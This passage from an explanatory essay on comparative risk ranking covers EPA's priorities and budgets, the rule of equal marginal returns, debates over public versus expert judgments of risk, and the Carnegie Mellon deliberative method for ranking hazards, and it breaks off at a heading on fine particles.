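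A different planning system also took over some of the work of comparative risk ranking. The Government Performance and Results Act required federal agencies to write strategic plans and report on their progress, and EPA rearranged its budget to match the goals in its 1997 plan. One goal was for 95 percent of people on community water systems to have water that met health standards by 2005. A goal like this makes it easier to tell whether a program is working, but it doesn't show whether the next dollar should go to drinking water or to radon.

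The nearest equivalent today is probably the agency's short list of priority goals. EPA (2026) lists two for 2026 and 2027, which are to speed up permits and to reduce the risks from PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. A ranking of risks might have led to the PFAS goal, but it could not have led to the permit goal, which the agency justifies by economic growth and lower costs.

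The size of the whole budget is now in dispute as well. EPA (2025) asked for $4.16 billion for fiscal year 2026. The Environmental Defense Fund, which opposes the cuts, writes in *"Sound Science" and dropping IRIS raise serious health risks* that the White House has since proposed cutting $4.6 billion, or 52 percent of what Congress enacted for 2026. Those figures imply that Congress provided about $8.8 billion, more than twice the request. Because requests and enacted budgets can differ this much, the proposed budgets of 1993 and 1994 are not a reliable record of what EPA spent. The new proposal would also close EPA's research office, which was still ranking its work partly by relative risk in 2000.

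## Does a gap between risk and spending show that the spending is wrong?

People who thought the country had its environmental priorities wrong often compared hazardous waste with radon. Fortune magazine did so in 1991, and Adam Finkel repeats its figures in the opening chapter of *Worst Things First?* (1994), which he edited with Dominic Golding. The United States was spending at least $6 billion a year to clean up waste sites, which EPA estimated probably caused fewer than 500 cancer deaths a year. It was spending about $100 million a year on radon, which might cause as many as 20,000 cancer deaths a year. That is $12 million for each potential victim of hazardous waste and $5,000 for each potential victim of radon.

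These ratios divide spending by the deaths that still happen, not by the deaths the spending prevents, so they don't measure the cost of saving a life. A program that prevented every death would leave none to divide by and would look infinitely wasteful. The radon figure also doesn't mean that another $5,000 would save someone. To decide whether to move money between programs, one needs to know how many deaths an extra dollar would prevent in each program and how many more people would die if a program lost a dollar.

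### An example with three problems

A hypothetical agency deals with toxic gas in houses, faulty heaters, and germs in tap water, and it can spend money only in blocks of $100 million a year.

| Problem | Present spending | Deaths a year now (residual risk) | Deaths a year without controls (inherent risk) | Deaths averted by an extra $100 million | Deaths added by a $100 million cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
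| Indoor gas | $100 million | 10,000 | 10,200 | 60 | 200 |
| Faulty heaters | $100 million | 400 | 700 | 150 | 300 |
| Germs in tap water | $500 million | 100 | 20,000 | 40 | 200 |

Gas ranks first by residual risk, followed by heaters and then germs. Germs rank first by inherent risk, followed by gas and then heaters. Heaters rank first by what an extra $100 million would achieve, followed by gas and then germs.

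Moving $100 million of the agency's budget to another problem would not save any lives on balance, even though the agency spends five-sevenths of its money on the problem that kills the fewest people. Moving it from tap water to heaters, where new money would save the most lives, would prevent 150 deaths but cause 200.

Deeper cuts to the tap water program would be much worse. Suppose its five blocks prevent 12,000, 5,000, 2,000, 700 and 200 deaths a year, in the order the agency would add them. Losing the last two blocks would then allow 900 more deaths a year, and closing the program would allow 19,900. Morgenstern acknowledged that EPA's staff had not examined what would be lost if the agency reduced its efforts, so the 1987 rankings could directly inform only decisions about where to do more.

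It is easier to decide where to spend new money. If a second extra block for heaters would prevent 75 deaths, an agency with $300 million more should spend the first two blocks on heaters and the last on the gas, even though the gas causes 95 percent of the remaining deaths.

The general rule is to spend until marginal risk reduction per dollar is equal across problems. Write *R*₁(*x*₁) for the deaths that problem 1 causes when the agency spends *x*₁ on it, and so on for the others. If returns diminish as spending rises, a fixed budget prevents the most deaths when

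−*R*₁′(*x*₁) = −*R*₂′(*x*₂) = −*R*₃′(*x*₃)

for all the problems that receive money. Each term is the number of deaths that one more dollar would prevent. If the terms differ, the agency can save lives by moving a dollar from the problem with the lower figure to the one with the higher. The size of each risk does not appear in the condition at all, only how fast the risk falls as spending rises. Where money comes in large blocks, the terms can't be exactly equal, and the test is whether any block would do more good elsewhere. The invented budget passes.

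Hammitt, in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, makes the same point with three hypothetical risks, A, B and C, listed from largest to smallest. Because C falls fastest per dollar and B slowest, new money should go to C first, then A, then B. He concludes that ranking risks is neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing them as far as a budget allows. Ranking risks can still be a useful shortcut if the largest risks also fall fastest per dollar, which tends to be true when reducing people's exposure costs about the same for each hazard. Ranking actions takes much more information, including how well each action works, what it costs, and whether it makes another risk worse.

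Readers of *Reducing Risk* soon confused the two kinds of ranking, and experiments suggest that people are drawn to the worst problem. *The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) reports nine experiments with 3,653 participants, including a sample of managers. In a typical choice, a person wins only if two independent events both happen. One has a 20 percent chance and the other 40 percent, so the chance of winning is 8 percent. Raising the 20 percent chance to 35 percent, or the 40 percent chance to 70 percent, would increase the chance of winning to 14 percent. Participants tended to prefer improving the lower chance, even when they could instead raise the higher one to 74 percent, which would have been slightly better. The bias did not appear when participants saw the same options as two complete lotteries.

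EPA's problems are different, because deaths from radon and deaths from pesticides simply add up. The experiments therefore don't show that anyone misjudged EPA's budget. But they suggest that people given a list of threats may overrate work on the top item.

### Morgenstern's reply

Morgenstern's suspicion that money should move toward the neglected high risks, despite the lack of any study of costs and controls, rests on two propositions:

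1. Returns diminish within each program, because the first actions are the most cost-effective and later ones progressively less so.
2. The first actions on any large risk are extremely cost-effective in absolute terms, even if ordinary regulation cannot reach it. At a minimum, an agency can pay for research, public education and work on new legislation.

The argument depends mostly on the second proposition, because diminishing returns alone show only that the first dollar spent on radon does more than the hundred-millionth, not that it does more than the next dollar spent on waste sites.

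The propositions are jointly plausible for a hazard that is large, little studied and cheap to detect. A small survey can find the worst-affected houses, but there is no reason to expect the same survey to be as useful the fifth time. The argument is weaker in four situations.

*Small programs may achieve nothing.* Shifrin argues that some research programs need a "critical mass" of funding before they produce significant results. If a study needs $50 million to reach an answer, the first $40 million may buy nothing, so the return on each added dollar rises before it falls. Cutting every program by an equal percentage may therefore push the smallest ones below the useful minimum and waste what the agency still spends on them.

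*There may be no good first step.* Radon is an awkward example for Morgenstern because EPA could do little about it except publish advice. His list of research, education and legislation is sensible, but each saves lives only if somebody later acts on it.

*An old program may not have done its best work first.* In Morgenstern's own account, EPA's programs followed statutes and deadlines. An agency that worked in that order may still have cheap, effective measures left to take in its best-funded programs.

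*Someone else may already be spending on the risk.* EPA put little effort into consumer products, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission had the main responsibility for them, so any EPA spending there would have added to what the government was already spending.

The case for taking money away from waste sites rests on more than his two propositions. In the invented example, the tap water budget is worth keeping because it holds down a large inherent risk. But EPA's staff thought waste-site risks looked low even without a long history of control. If they were right, cleaning up every site could not prevent many more than the roughly 500 cancer deaths a year that EPA estimated, whatever the cleanup cost.

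This makes Fortune's figures more useful than they first appear. If spending $6 billion a year on waste sites could prevent at most about 500 cancer deaths, spending the same money on radon would do better as long as it prevented more than 500. Five hundred deaths is 2.5 percent of EPA's highest estimate of radon deaths and 10 percent of its lowest.

It's a low bar, and it supports Morgenstern's suspicion better than the rankings alone do. But the comparison counts only cancer, and it sets a year's spending against a year's deaths, even though a cleaned site stays clean for decades and a repaired basement may too. Some cleanup also protects groundwater that nobody drinks yet. The figures are a good reason to investigate moving the money to radon, but nobody had worked out what $6 billion would achieve there.

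An agency that allocates only new money needs to know less, because it can ignore the effects of cuts. Finkel noted that this also has a political advantage, because if every program keeps its existing funding, the agency can make some problems a lower priority without taking anything from their supporters. But this approach requires the budget to grow.

### Whose money?

The 1987 comparison measured EPA's effort, but most of the money Americans spend on pollution control never passes through the agency. Driesen (2001), in *Getting Our Priorities Straight*, argues that this makes EPA's budget a poor guide to the country's priorities. The government pays to clean up many Superfund sites, then tries to recover the cost. Under the Clean Air Act, it mostly writes rules, and private firms pay for the equipment. In total, the country spends far more on clean air than on Superfund, even though Superfund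 gets more federal money.

Driesen adds that an uneven budget need not reflect priorities. A lawyer may care equally about two clients but spend more hours on one's antitrust case than on the other's simple divorce because the antitrust case is harder. Old waste sites are also hard cases, since it may be unclear which of many companies should pay. He also warns against judging priorities by results. An agency can fail to control a dangerous substance because a court blocked its efforts, just as a student can work hard at a course and still fail.

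This is a good explanation of why waste took a larger share of EPA's budget than air did. It is a weaker explanation for radon and indoor air, where EPA did little and had few powers to make private owners spend anything. Even if a task is expensive because it's hard, the same money might prevent more harm if spent on an easier one.

Driesen mainly criticized Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, and the law professor Cass Sunstein, who both used large differences in cost per life saved as evidence of bad priorities. Driesen replies that such differences show at most that some rules are too strict and others too lax, not that government tackles problems in the wrong order. He is right about the distinction, but the equal-returns rule also covers how far to go with each problem. An agency that tackles problems in the right order can still save fewer lives than possible if it does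 too much about one and too little about another.

His point about private money is a stronger objection. When the government relaxes a regulation, the money companies save does not become available for reducing other risks, as Senator Durenberger had also argued. The rule of equal returns can therefore guide transfers only within a budget that somebody controls.

### Splitting and merging the list

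The ranking of problems by size depends on how one divides them. The figures in this table are invented, and every row totals 2,250 deaths a year.

| How the list divides the problems | Order, with deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Four broad items | Outdoor air 900, radon 600, drinking water 400, household fumes 350 |
| Outdoor air split by pollutant | Radon 600, drinking water 400, fine particles 380, household fumes 350, ozone 300, carbon monoxide 220 |
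| Radon and household fumes merged | Indoor air 950, outdoor air 900, drinking water 400 |

The first list treats outdoor air as a single item and ranks it first. The second splits it by pollutant, and radon leads while the worst outdoor pollutant comes third. The third makes outdoor air a single item again but ranks it below indoor air. A program manager could therefore improve a problem's chance of a high rank by asking for a broad category.

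Hammitt argues that there is no principle for deciding which list is correct. One could divide particles further by size, and the small ones would probably rank well above the large ones. Outdoor air's place in Konisky's tally of health rankings also varied with how the categories were divided.

Ranking actions avoids much of this. A filter on truck exhaust prevents the same number of deaths per dollar whether the truck's smoke counts under particles, vehicles or outdoor air. Hammitt suggests estimating the cost-effectiveness of measures first, then grouping those with similar results. As evidence that this is feasible on a large scale, he cites estimates by Tammy Tengs and colleagues for more than 500 life-saving measures in toxin control, injury prevention and medicine.

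Grouping can still mislead if the measures in a group are very different. "Clean up waste sites" might cover both a new water supply for a town with a poisoned well, which could be cheap for the harm it prevents, and digging up a field that nobody lives near. The program's average would understate how much harm each dollar prevents in the town and overstate it for the field.

### Uncertain estimates and rare disasters

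The examples so far have used exact numbers, which EPA did not have. Suppose an extra $100 million would prevent between 50 and 450 deaths if spent on heaters, and between 6 and 600 if spent on the indoor gas. Heaters may still be the better choice, but the ranges overlap so much that this order could easily be wrong. A small trial of both measures might then be a better use of the next few million dollars than choosing one on present evidence.

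A published range can also be much too narrow. In EPA Journal, Reilly gave the 1991 forecast of skin cancer deaths from ozone loss a margin of 25 percent either way. That forecast was 21 times higher than the previous one, so a 25 percent margin on the previous forecast would have been far too small to include it. Margins of this kind cover uncertainty within a model but not the chance that a new measurement will overturn the model.

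For some hazards, the answer depends on the starting assumption. Hammitt imagines a rule that treats a chemical as a carcinogen if it gives people more than a one in a million chance of cancer. No practical experiment can detect such a small risk. Given the same evidence, regulators will classify the chemical as safe if they presume it safe until proven otherwise, and as dangerous if they presume the opposite.

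Rare disasters are also hard to rank. A pollutant that kills 1,000 people every year does the same average harm as a type of accident that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million. But there is a 97 percent chance that 30 years will pass without the accident, and a ranking based on deaths in those years would then put it below the pollutant.

The standard remedy is to multiply probability by impact. Ensia's *How does climate stack up against other worst case scenarios* recommends doing this for each possible catastrophe and comparing the result with the cost of action. A measure that cut the chance of the accident by a tenth would then count as preventing 100 deaths a year, and it could compete for funding with measures on heaters and tap water. The article suggests that catastrophes probably don't need to compete with each other yet, since society is far from spending all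 its resources on them.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify more work on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They think the case holds without longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

Multiplying requires a probability, and there may be no good way to estimate one for an event that has never happened. If the chance of the accident is really one in 10,000 a year, its average harm falls from 1,000 deaths a year to 100, and 30 years without an accident would hardly help anyone tell which figure is right. Averages also treat a million deaths at once as no worse than 1,000 deaths a year for 1,000 years. Many people would disagree, because a large enough disaster can destroy the institutions that would help a country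 recover.

### The debate in Worst Things First?

*Worst Things First?* collects the papers from a conference that Resources for the Future held in Annapolis, Maryland, in November 1992, where EPA officials explained their plans for setting priorities by risk and critics proposed alternatives. Finkel distinguishes a "hard" and a "soft" version of the method. In the hard version, experts estimate deaths or damaged areas, compare them with costs, and recommend the cheapest reductions. In the soft version, the public works with the experts from an early stage, and qualities such as dread and unfairness can change the ranking. The hard version is closer to the equal-returns rule, but only if analysts use the cost of further reductions rather than ratios like Fortune's.

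Some participants thought that ranking problems was an intellectual exercise when the country needed solutions. Mary O'Brien titled her paper "A Proposal to Address, Rather than Rank, Environmental Problems". Peter Montague, an environmental activist who drew on her ideas, objected in Rachel's Hazardous Waste News' *Risk Assessment* (1994) that comparing risks to set priorities means deciding "which problems will be ignored". He wanted a national commitment to solve all of them. Each county would report on its environment every two or three years, and each business would publish an audit of ways to reduce the harm it did. Businesses could reject these options but would have to explain why, and he expected public pressure to make them act.

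The Center for Risk Management at Resources for the Future argued that once people accept that resources are scarce, they can't avoid setting priorities. Montague answered that resources had always been scarce and that dividing them was a job for politics. He also pointed out that the center's corporate supporters included Dow, DuPont and Monsanto, which had an interest in spending less on cleanup.

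Resources would still be limited under his proposal, and a county with two inspectors would have to choose which factory to visit first. But the audits would have produced a list of possible measures with reasons for and against each, which EPA's rankings lacked. If the businesses also reported the costs honestly, the list would provide most of the information needed to compare marginal returns.

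The biologist Barry Commoner wanted to prevent pollution at its source. In an address at an EPA seminar, Commoner (1988) said that new forms of pollution, such as smog and acid rain, had appeared and rapidly intensified from 1950 onward. He blamed technologies that industry had adopted since the Second World War. According to Kirkus Reviews (1990), he thought regulators had failed because they haggled over limits and controls instead of changing how industry made things, and his remedies included recycling up to 90 percent of trash.

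A ranking by problem can easily undervalue prevention of this kind. Suppose that redesigning a process costs $100 million and prevents 50 deaths from air pollution, 50 from water pollution and 50 among workers, while a filter that costs the same prevents 100 deaths from air pollution. The redesign prevents more deaths in total, but an air program that counts only deaths from air pollution will choose the filter.

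John Graham of Harvard replied to Commoner in the paper "Hammers Don't Cut Wood", which argued that the country needed both pollution prevention and comparative risk assessment. This seems right. Industry can't redesign every process at once, and some redesigns replace one hazard with another, so somebody has to compare what each change would achieve.

Nicholas Ashford proposed a strategy based on innovation in industry. One argument for such an approach is that the best time to act on a risk depends on the opportunity to reduce it as well as its size. If cleaner equipment costs $10 million to install while a factory is being rebuilt this year, but $40 million afterwards, acting now prevents four times as much harm per dollar. An agency working down a fixed list of risks would miss that chance if the factory's pollution ranked tenth.

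James Wilson's reply to Ashford is titled "Promoting Innovation 'The Easy Way'". An agency that takes opportunities as they come will hear most about the ones somebody is promoting, so it needs at least a rough estimate of risk to judge which are good. A standing threshold would help. The agency would take any opportunity that prevents more harm per dollar than the weakest project it now funds.

Robert Bullard argued for environmental justice as another alternative, which raised the separate questions of who bears a risk and who gets to rank it. By the end of the conference, participants generally agreed that several ways to set priorities were legitimate. They still disagreed about whether these approaches could work together and how the country should choose its priorities.

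## Who should rank the risks, and can they do it consistently?

EPA's staff in 1987 and Vermont's citizen committee in 1990 both placed indoor air pollution among the worst threats to health, while polls and surveys found the public much less worried about it. Bostrom reports in *Risk Perceptions* that people sometimes call this kind of gap the "objective-perceived risk dichotomy". The phrase assumes that the experts' ranking is the true one, which is the point in dispute.

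### Fear as a guide to spending

People who want risk rankings to rest mainly on expert estimates argue that public concern often has little to do with the size of a danger, and that acting on that concern can lead to deaths. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, fear of flying led some Americans to drive instead, which was riskier.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why risks that experts consider minor can arouse strong concern and have large economic effects. It argues that news media, campaign groups and officials can amplify a warning as they pass it on, and that the public's response then does further damage. If so, an agency that sets its priorities by public concern lets news coverage shape its budget. People exposed to radon, which is invisible and nobody's fault, would get less help than people living near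 a notorious dump, even if radon were going to kill many more people.

But publicity only explains how concern spreads, and a heavily publicized danger may still be serious. In *Perception of Risk*, Slovic (1987) argues that a small accident in an unfamiliar system, such as a nuclear reactor, can alarm people more than a train wreck that kills many, because they take it as a sign of worse to come. That inference is reasonable when nobody has much experience with the system.

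Some apparent errors are also smaller than they look. In *Comparative Risk Analysis*, Hammitt cites research on blood transfusions in which people would pay more to reduce their risk of catching HIV than their risk of catching hepatitis, even when the hepatitis risk was 75 times larger. HIV was far deadlier at the time, so counting deaths rather than infections might have justified much of a difference that otherwise looks like pure dread.

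### What people count besides deaths

Slovic was summarizing a decade of "psychometric" studies, meant to measure what people mean when they call something risky. Participants rate a long list of hazards on how risky each one is overall and on scales such as how much they dread it, how new it is and how many people it could kill at once. The researchers average the ratings and use factor analysis, a statistical technique, to look for a few dimensions that underlie the many scales.

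Studies of risk perception repeatedly found two dimensions. *Dread risk* combines dread, lack of control, potential for catastrophe, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. *Unknown risk* combines newness, invisibility, delayed effects, and poor scientific understanding. In one study of 30 hazards, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while risk-assessment experts ranked it 20th.

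*Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2005) reports that the two dimensions explained roughly 50 to 61 percent of the variation in how risky three lay groups judged the hazards to be. For the experts, they explained about 4 percent, because the experts' judgments followed expected deaths more closely. Slovic concluded that public attitudes contained wisdom as well as error, and that the public had a richer idea of risk than the experts did.

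Critics replied that averaging inflated these results. Across hazards, the correlation between average ratings of dread and perceived risk was 0.68. When researchers compared individuals' ratings of one hazard at a time, it averaged 0.19. Willis and colleagues point out that the two correlations measure different things. The lower one measures whether someone who dreads nuclear power more than other people do also thinks it riskier than they do. A ranking of hazards depends on the higher one, which measures whether the more dreaded hazards seem riskier.

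To separate the two effects, they asked 30 laypeople to rate 34 ecological hazards on 17 attributes and analyzed each person's ratings separately. The dimensions explained less than they had with averaged ratings, but the drop was much smaller than the critics' figures had suggested. So individuals do seem to judge hazards by more than the number of deaths.

That doesn't settle whether a government should do the same. The law professor Donald Hornstein argued that it should in his 1992 article *Reclaiming Environmental Law*. He thought that comparative risk looks neutral but, in its "hard" form, adopts the contested moral rule of minimizing total expected loss. Suppose that ten people a year die from a nearby factory's fumes and ten die in mountain climbing accidents. The totals are the same, but most people would think the government owes more to the factory's neighbors, who did not agree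 to the danger and get nothing in return for it.

In *Lessons from federal pesticide regulation on the paradigms and politics of environmental law reform*, Hornstein (1993) also rejected the idea that "mere politics" was the only alternative to scientific risk assessment. He proposed a "cause-oriented approach", which would change the incentives that shape farming instead of ranking the pesticides that result.

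A defender of expert estimates can accept that consent and fairness matter and still ask how much. If an agency protects the neighbors first when the same money could have saved more climbers, it has accepted some extra deaths for the sake of fairness and ought to know roughly how many. Hammitt describes a way to find out, which he calls *willingness to sacrifice*. If people consider an imposed risk that kills 60 as important as a chosen risk that kills 100, the 40-death difference measures the weight they give to consent. Measuring this weight prevents an agency from using "values" to justify whatever budget it already has, though it does not refute Hornstein.

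Much of the criticism also applies more to the hard version than to ranking in general. Paterson and Andrews report that most of it concerned risk assessment's inability to capture the full range of public values. They examine Washington's Environment 2010 project to see whether a ranking could reflect more of those values.

### Who bears the harm

Advocates of environmental justice object that a national total hides how unevenly people share the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that two pollutants each kill 100 people a year. The first affects 250 million people, each with about a one in 36,000 chance of dying from it over 70 years. The second affects only 50,000 people living beside a few plants, and their chance is about one in seven. A ranking by total deaths, like the 1987 cancer ranking, would rank the two equally.

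A list of problems can also hide the combined harm to a single place. If a neighborhood has a refinery, a truck depot, an incinerator and old lead pipes, each adds a few deaths to a different national total. The list doesn't show that the same people suffer from all four, and if the neighborhood is poor, its residents may also find it hardest to move away.

One reply is to report the distribution next to the total, or to make fairness a criterion, as Vermont did. Another is that ranking by totals need not hurt poor communities. Moving money from remote waste sites to lead in old housing, for example, might help poor children most. This is plausible, but the totals don't show who benefits, so checking it would also require reporting the distribution. Neither reply fully deals with the neighborhood's combined burden, which an agency would have to study place by place.

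### Where the public fits in

Perhac (1998), in *Comparative Risk Assessment: Where Does the Public Fit In?*, criticizes comparative risk projects for not always explaining why they involved the public. He distinguishes political, normative and epistemic reasons. A political reason might be that people are more likely to accept a ranking they helped to make. A normative reason is that people who live with a risk have a right to a say. An epistemic reason is that they know something the analysts don't, such as how often children play on a contaminated lot.

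These three reasons call for different participants. A project that needs political acceptance should invite the groups that could block its plan. Everyone exposed to a risk has a right to a say, but a few residents may be able to supply the local knowledge. None of these reasons makes laypeople better at judging how strongly a chemical causes cancer.

An obvious compromise is for scientists to estimate the harms and the public to weigh them. In his paper on improving comparative risk, Hammitt noted that ranking requires values, on which risk experts have little special expertise. His survey illustrates the problem. At a Duke University conference in November 1996, he asked 56 participants, most of them professionals or students in risk-related fields, to sort 24 risks into high, medium and low groups of eight.

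Their answers mostly followed the number of deaths. About 62 percent rated car accidents high, compared with 4 percent for airline accidents. Two-thirds rated smoking high as a risk to smokers, but only 20 percent did so for second-hand smoke, which people breathe without choosing to. The participants were split on five of the risks, including hazardous waste, with at least a fifth choosing each of the three groups. They had no data sheets and no chance to discuss the risks. Better preparation might have brought them closer to agreement, or it might equally have shown that they disagreed about values.

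Analysts also make value judgments while producing their estimates, which blurs the proposed division of labor. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people a year who would each have lived another five years, and another kills 20 children a year who would each have lived another 70. The first is worse if the analyst counts deaths, but the second is worse by years of life lost (1,400 against 500). The National Academies warned that people may dispute judgments made at every step of describing a risk. Their *Deliberation* proposes combining analysis and discussion throughout the work, instead of waiting until the numbers are finished to bring in the public.

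### The Carnegie Mellon procedure

In the mid-1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began turning this compromise into a testable method. *Ranking Risks* (Fischhoff, 1995) offered an early general procedure, and *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) gives the fullest account of the motives. In most earlier exercises, the categories and attributes had varied widely, the materials had not helped people compare risks, and nobody had checked whether another group would reach the same result. In a grant summary, EPA's *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, the researchers conceded that these flaws had done little harm where the main aim was to get people talking, but they thought regulators who wanted to use a ranking needed something better.

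The procedure has changed slightly between studies, but it goes roughly as follows:

1. *Define the categories.* The researchers divide the hazards into items that match how the responsible agency is organized. This is close to what EPA did in 1987 and the opposite of what the Science Advisory Board recommended, but it makes the result easier for managers to use.
2. *Choose the attributes.* These describe every hazard in the same terms. They include average deaths per year and the most deaths in a single event, as well as features from the psychometric studies, such as whether people can control their exposure.
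3. *Write summary sheets.* Experts describe each hazard in about four pages, with a standard table of attributes, low, best and high estimates where the data allow, and an account of existing controls.
4. *Rank alone, in two ways.* Participants read the sheets and put the hazards in order of overall concern. They then say how important each attribute is, and the researchers calculate the order that those answers imply.
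5. *Rank as a group.* Participants compare the two orders, discuss the hazards and agree on a joint ranking.
6. *Rank alone again.* Each person gives a final ranking and is free to depart from the group's.

The fourth step is meant to expose inconsistencies. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A participant gives deaths a weight of 0.5, lasting illness 0.3 and lack of control 0.2. School bus accidents score 80, 20 and 40 on the three attributes, and asbestos in the classrooms scores 20, 70 and 90. The weighted totals are

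Bus accidents: 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 54

Asbestos: 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 90 = 49

If the participant put asbestos first, that ranking conflicts with the one implied by the weights. The participant may have overlooked the deaths from bus accidents, or may care more about lack of control than the weights suggest. The method does not specify which ranking to keep.

The team chose jury-like groups of ordinary members of the public for this work instead of representatives of interest groups. Minnesota also convened a citizens' jury of 20 people, chosen by stratified random sampling, to compare environmental risks, according to Participedia. A jury fits Perhac's normative reason better than his political one, since its members don't represent organizations that could support or block a plan.

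### Testing it on managers and the public

The first tests used an imaginary middle school with 22 risks to its students' health and safety. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested the procedure on 218 risk managers. The rankings people made directly were reasonably consistent with those calculated from the weights they gave each attribute, for individuals and groups alike. Different groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. This is possible because a hazard that does badly on most attributes will rank high under almost any weights. Both consistency and agreement were lower for a set of risks the researchers called high-variance.

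*Ecological Risk Ranking* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2004) added environmental damage and set the exercise in a fictional Midwestern county. In three sessions, 23 laypeople ranked ten hazards described by 20 attributes. They generally gave health and safety more weight than the environment, though the two sets of attributes overlapped in importance. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) repeated the approach in China, where five groups of eight or nine people ranked ten hazards based on a real city's environmental programs. It reports some hints of cultural differences, but none that substantially affected the method's performance.

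In the fall of 2012, three workshops in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica applied the procedure to homeland security. The 26 participants received $100 each for five to six hours' work on ten hazards, including hurricanes, oil spills and terrorist attacks.

The table shows the average correlation between pairs of participants' rankings before and after the exercise. A correlation of 1 means the rankings were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated. The last column shows how well participants thought their group's ranking represented their own concerns.

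| Test | Participants | Agreement at first | Agreement at the end | Represents own concerns (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan and colleagues, school | 218 risk managers | 0.59 | 0.86 | 4.8 |
| Willis and colleagues, county | 23 laypeople | 0.39 | 0.87 | 4.6 |
| Chinese city | Five groups of 8–9 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 5.2 |
| Homeland security | 26 laypeople | 0.15 to 0.44, by group | 0.54 to 0.77, by group | 4.3 |

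Agreement rose in every test, though in one homeland security group the rise was small enough to be chance. By the end, the laypeople in the county test agreed about as closely as the risk managers in the school test. Agreement *between* groups is better evidence that a ranking is repeatable, since members of one group have all heard the same discussion. The correlations between the three homeland security groups' rankings range from 0.78 to 0.88, which is high for groups that had never met.

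The groups differed most over a terrorist nuclear explosion, which they ranked first, third and sixth. Individuals were also divided, with some arguing that no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon and others that weapons always spread in the end. The hazard's summary sheet also had the widest range of estimates. People could not reach a stable rank through discussion when they disagreed about the probability of something that had never happened.

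Rising agreement may mean that people learned from the evidence or that they gave in to the group. In a regression on the homeland security results, the group's ranking had almost twice the weight of a person's first ranking in predicting their final one (0.66 against 0.36). In the county study, the figures were 0.84 and 0.17. People moved a long way toward their group but did not completely abandon their first views. Participants said that the sessions encouraged different opinions, but this is weak evidence against conformity, because people who conform may not notice it. Researchers later found that rankings made with the deliberative method were better informed and less biased than the results of a nationally representative survey.

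The homeland security workshops are also relevant to the dispute between Slovic's supporters and critics. Participants gave the most importance to the largest number of deaths in a single event, average deaths per year and serious injuries. They gave the least to the delay before health effects appear, scientific understanding and uncertainty. Potential for catastrophe still mattered after hours of study, which suggests that people care about avoiding it and are not just reacting to headlines. Unfamiliarity mattered much less. But the workshops could not test the justice objection, because fairness was not among the 17 attributes and facilitators told participants to consider the nation as a whole.

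### Agreement and accuracy

These experiments show that informed people can produce similar rankings and feel satisfied with them, but not that the rankings are correct. Everyone in a session reads the same sheets, so if a sheet overstates deaths from radon tenfold, every group may confidently rank radon too high. The ten homeland security sheets drew on more than 400 technical publications, but their best estimates still had to be chosen from ranges that could span several orders of magnitude.

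The samples are another limit. The homeland security participants were volunteers, mostly recruited through online advertisements, and 27 percent had a postgraduate degree, so their views may differ from the country's. Even a representative jury stops being typical of the public after a day of studying the evidence.

In EPA's *2000 Progress Report* (2000), the Carnegie Mellon team described the method's sheets as very labor-intensive to write and review. Studies have usually covered six to 14 hazards because more would confuse participants, so EPA's list of 31 would not fit in a single session. The team also thought decision-makers would need not just a list but a "thick description" of where participants agreed and disagreed and which risks were likely to cause trouble.

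Governments have adopted parts of the procedure. *A Standard Multi-Attribute Representation of Policy Options* reports that officials turned a variant into a "Concern Assessment Tool" that even a small consultation had the resources to use. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security used an adapted version to reach a consensus on which cross-border threats stood out.

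The department also commissioned summary sheets on 28 threats and hazards for its strategic planning, described in *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe and colleagues, 2018). The screening rules admitted only risks that the department had a major part in reducing, a kind of limit the Science Advisory Board had objected to in 1990. They also excluded climate change, on the grounds that it alters other hazards, such as floods, and is not a separate event.

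Nobody has shown that any of this work changed spending. In the 2012 workshops, participants were more concerned about natural disasters than about terrorism, while four of the six main drivers of risk in the department's strategic review concerned terrorism and only one concerned natural disasters. This reverses the 1987 pattern, because the laypeople's ranking was close to a ranking by expected deaths and the agency emphasized the more dreaded threat. Even with a much larger sample, the workshop results alone would not justify moving money from terrorism to natural disasters, because participants ranked their concern about each hazard and not what another dollar spent on it would achieve.

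## How have the 1987 and 1990 rankings held up?

Later evidence supports EPA's staff on the comparison that dominated the argument over spending: radon still appears to cause much more cancer than waste sites do. But the staff did not recognize how many people fine particles in outdoor air were killing, and they may have missed birth defects near waste sites.

A ranking can go wrong in three ways. It can misstate the size of a harm. It can measure the wrong type of harm, for example by counting cancers when a chemical mainly damages the brain. Or it can leave a problem off the list.

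An estimate can change even if the original was right, though. The 1987 staff ranked residual risk, so if later controls halved the deaths from a pollutant, the old estimate may have been correct when it was made. Estimates also change when analysts count different things.

| Problem | Judgment in 1987 | Later figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles | High for non-cancer health, as part of criteria air pollutants | About 96,000 US deaths in 2019, down from 197,000 in 2002 | Right band, but no idea of the size |
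| Indoor radon | 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancers a year | About 21,000 deaths a year | Held up |
| Abandoned waste sites, cancer | Just over 1,000 cases a year | 731 cases over 30 years at 150 sites, 652 of them at one site | Right to put it below radon |
| Abandoned waste sites, other health effects | Low | 20 to 25 percent higher risk of birth defects nearby | In doubt |
| Wildfire smoke | No item | About 24,100 deaths a year | Missing from the list |

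### Fine particles

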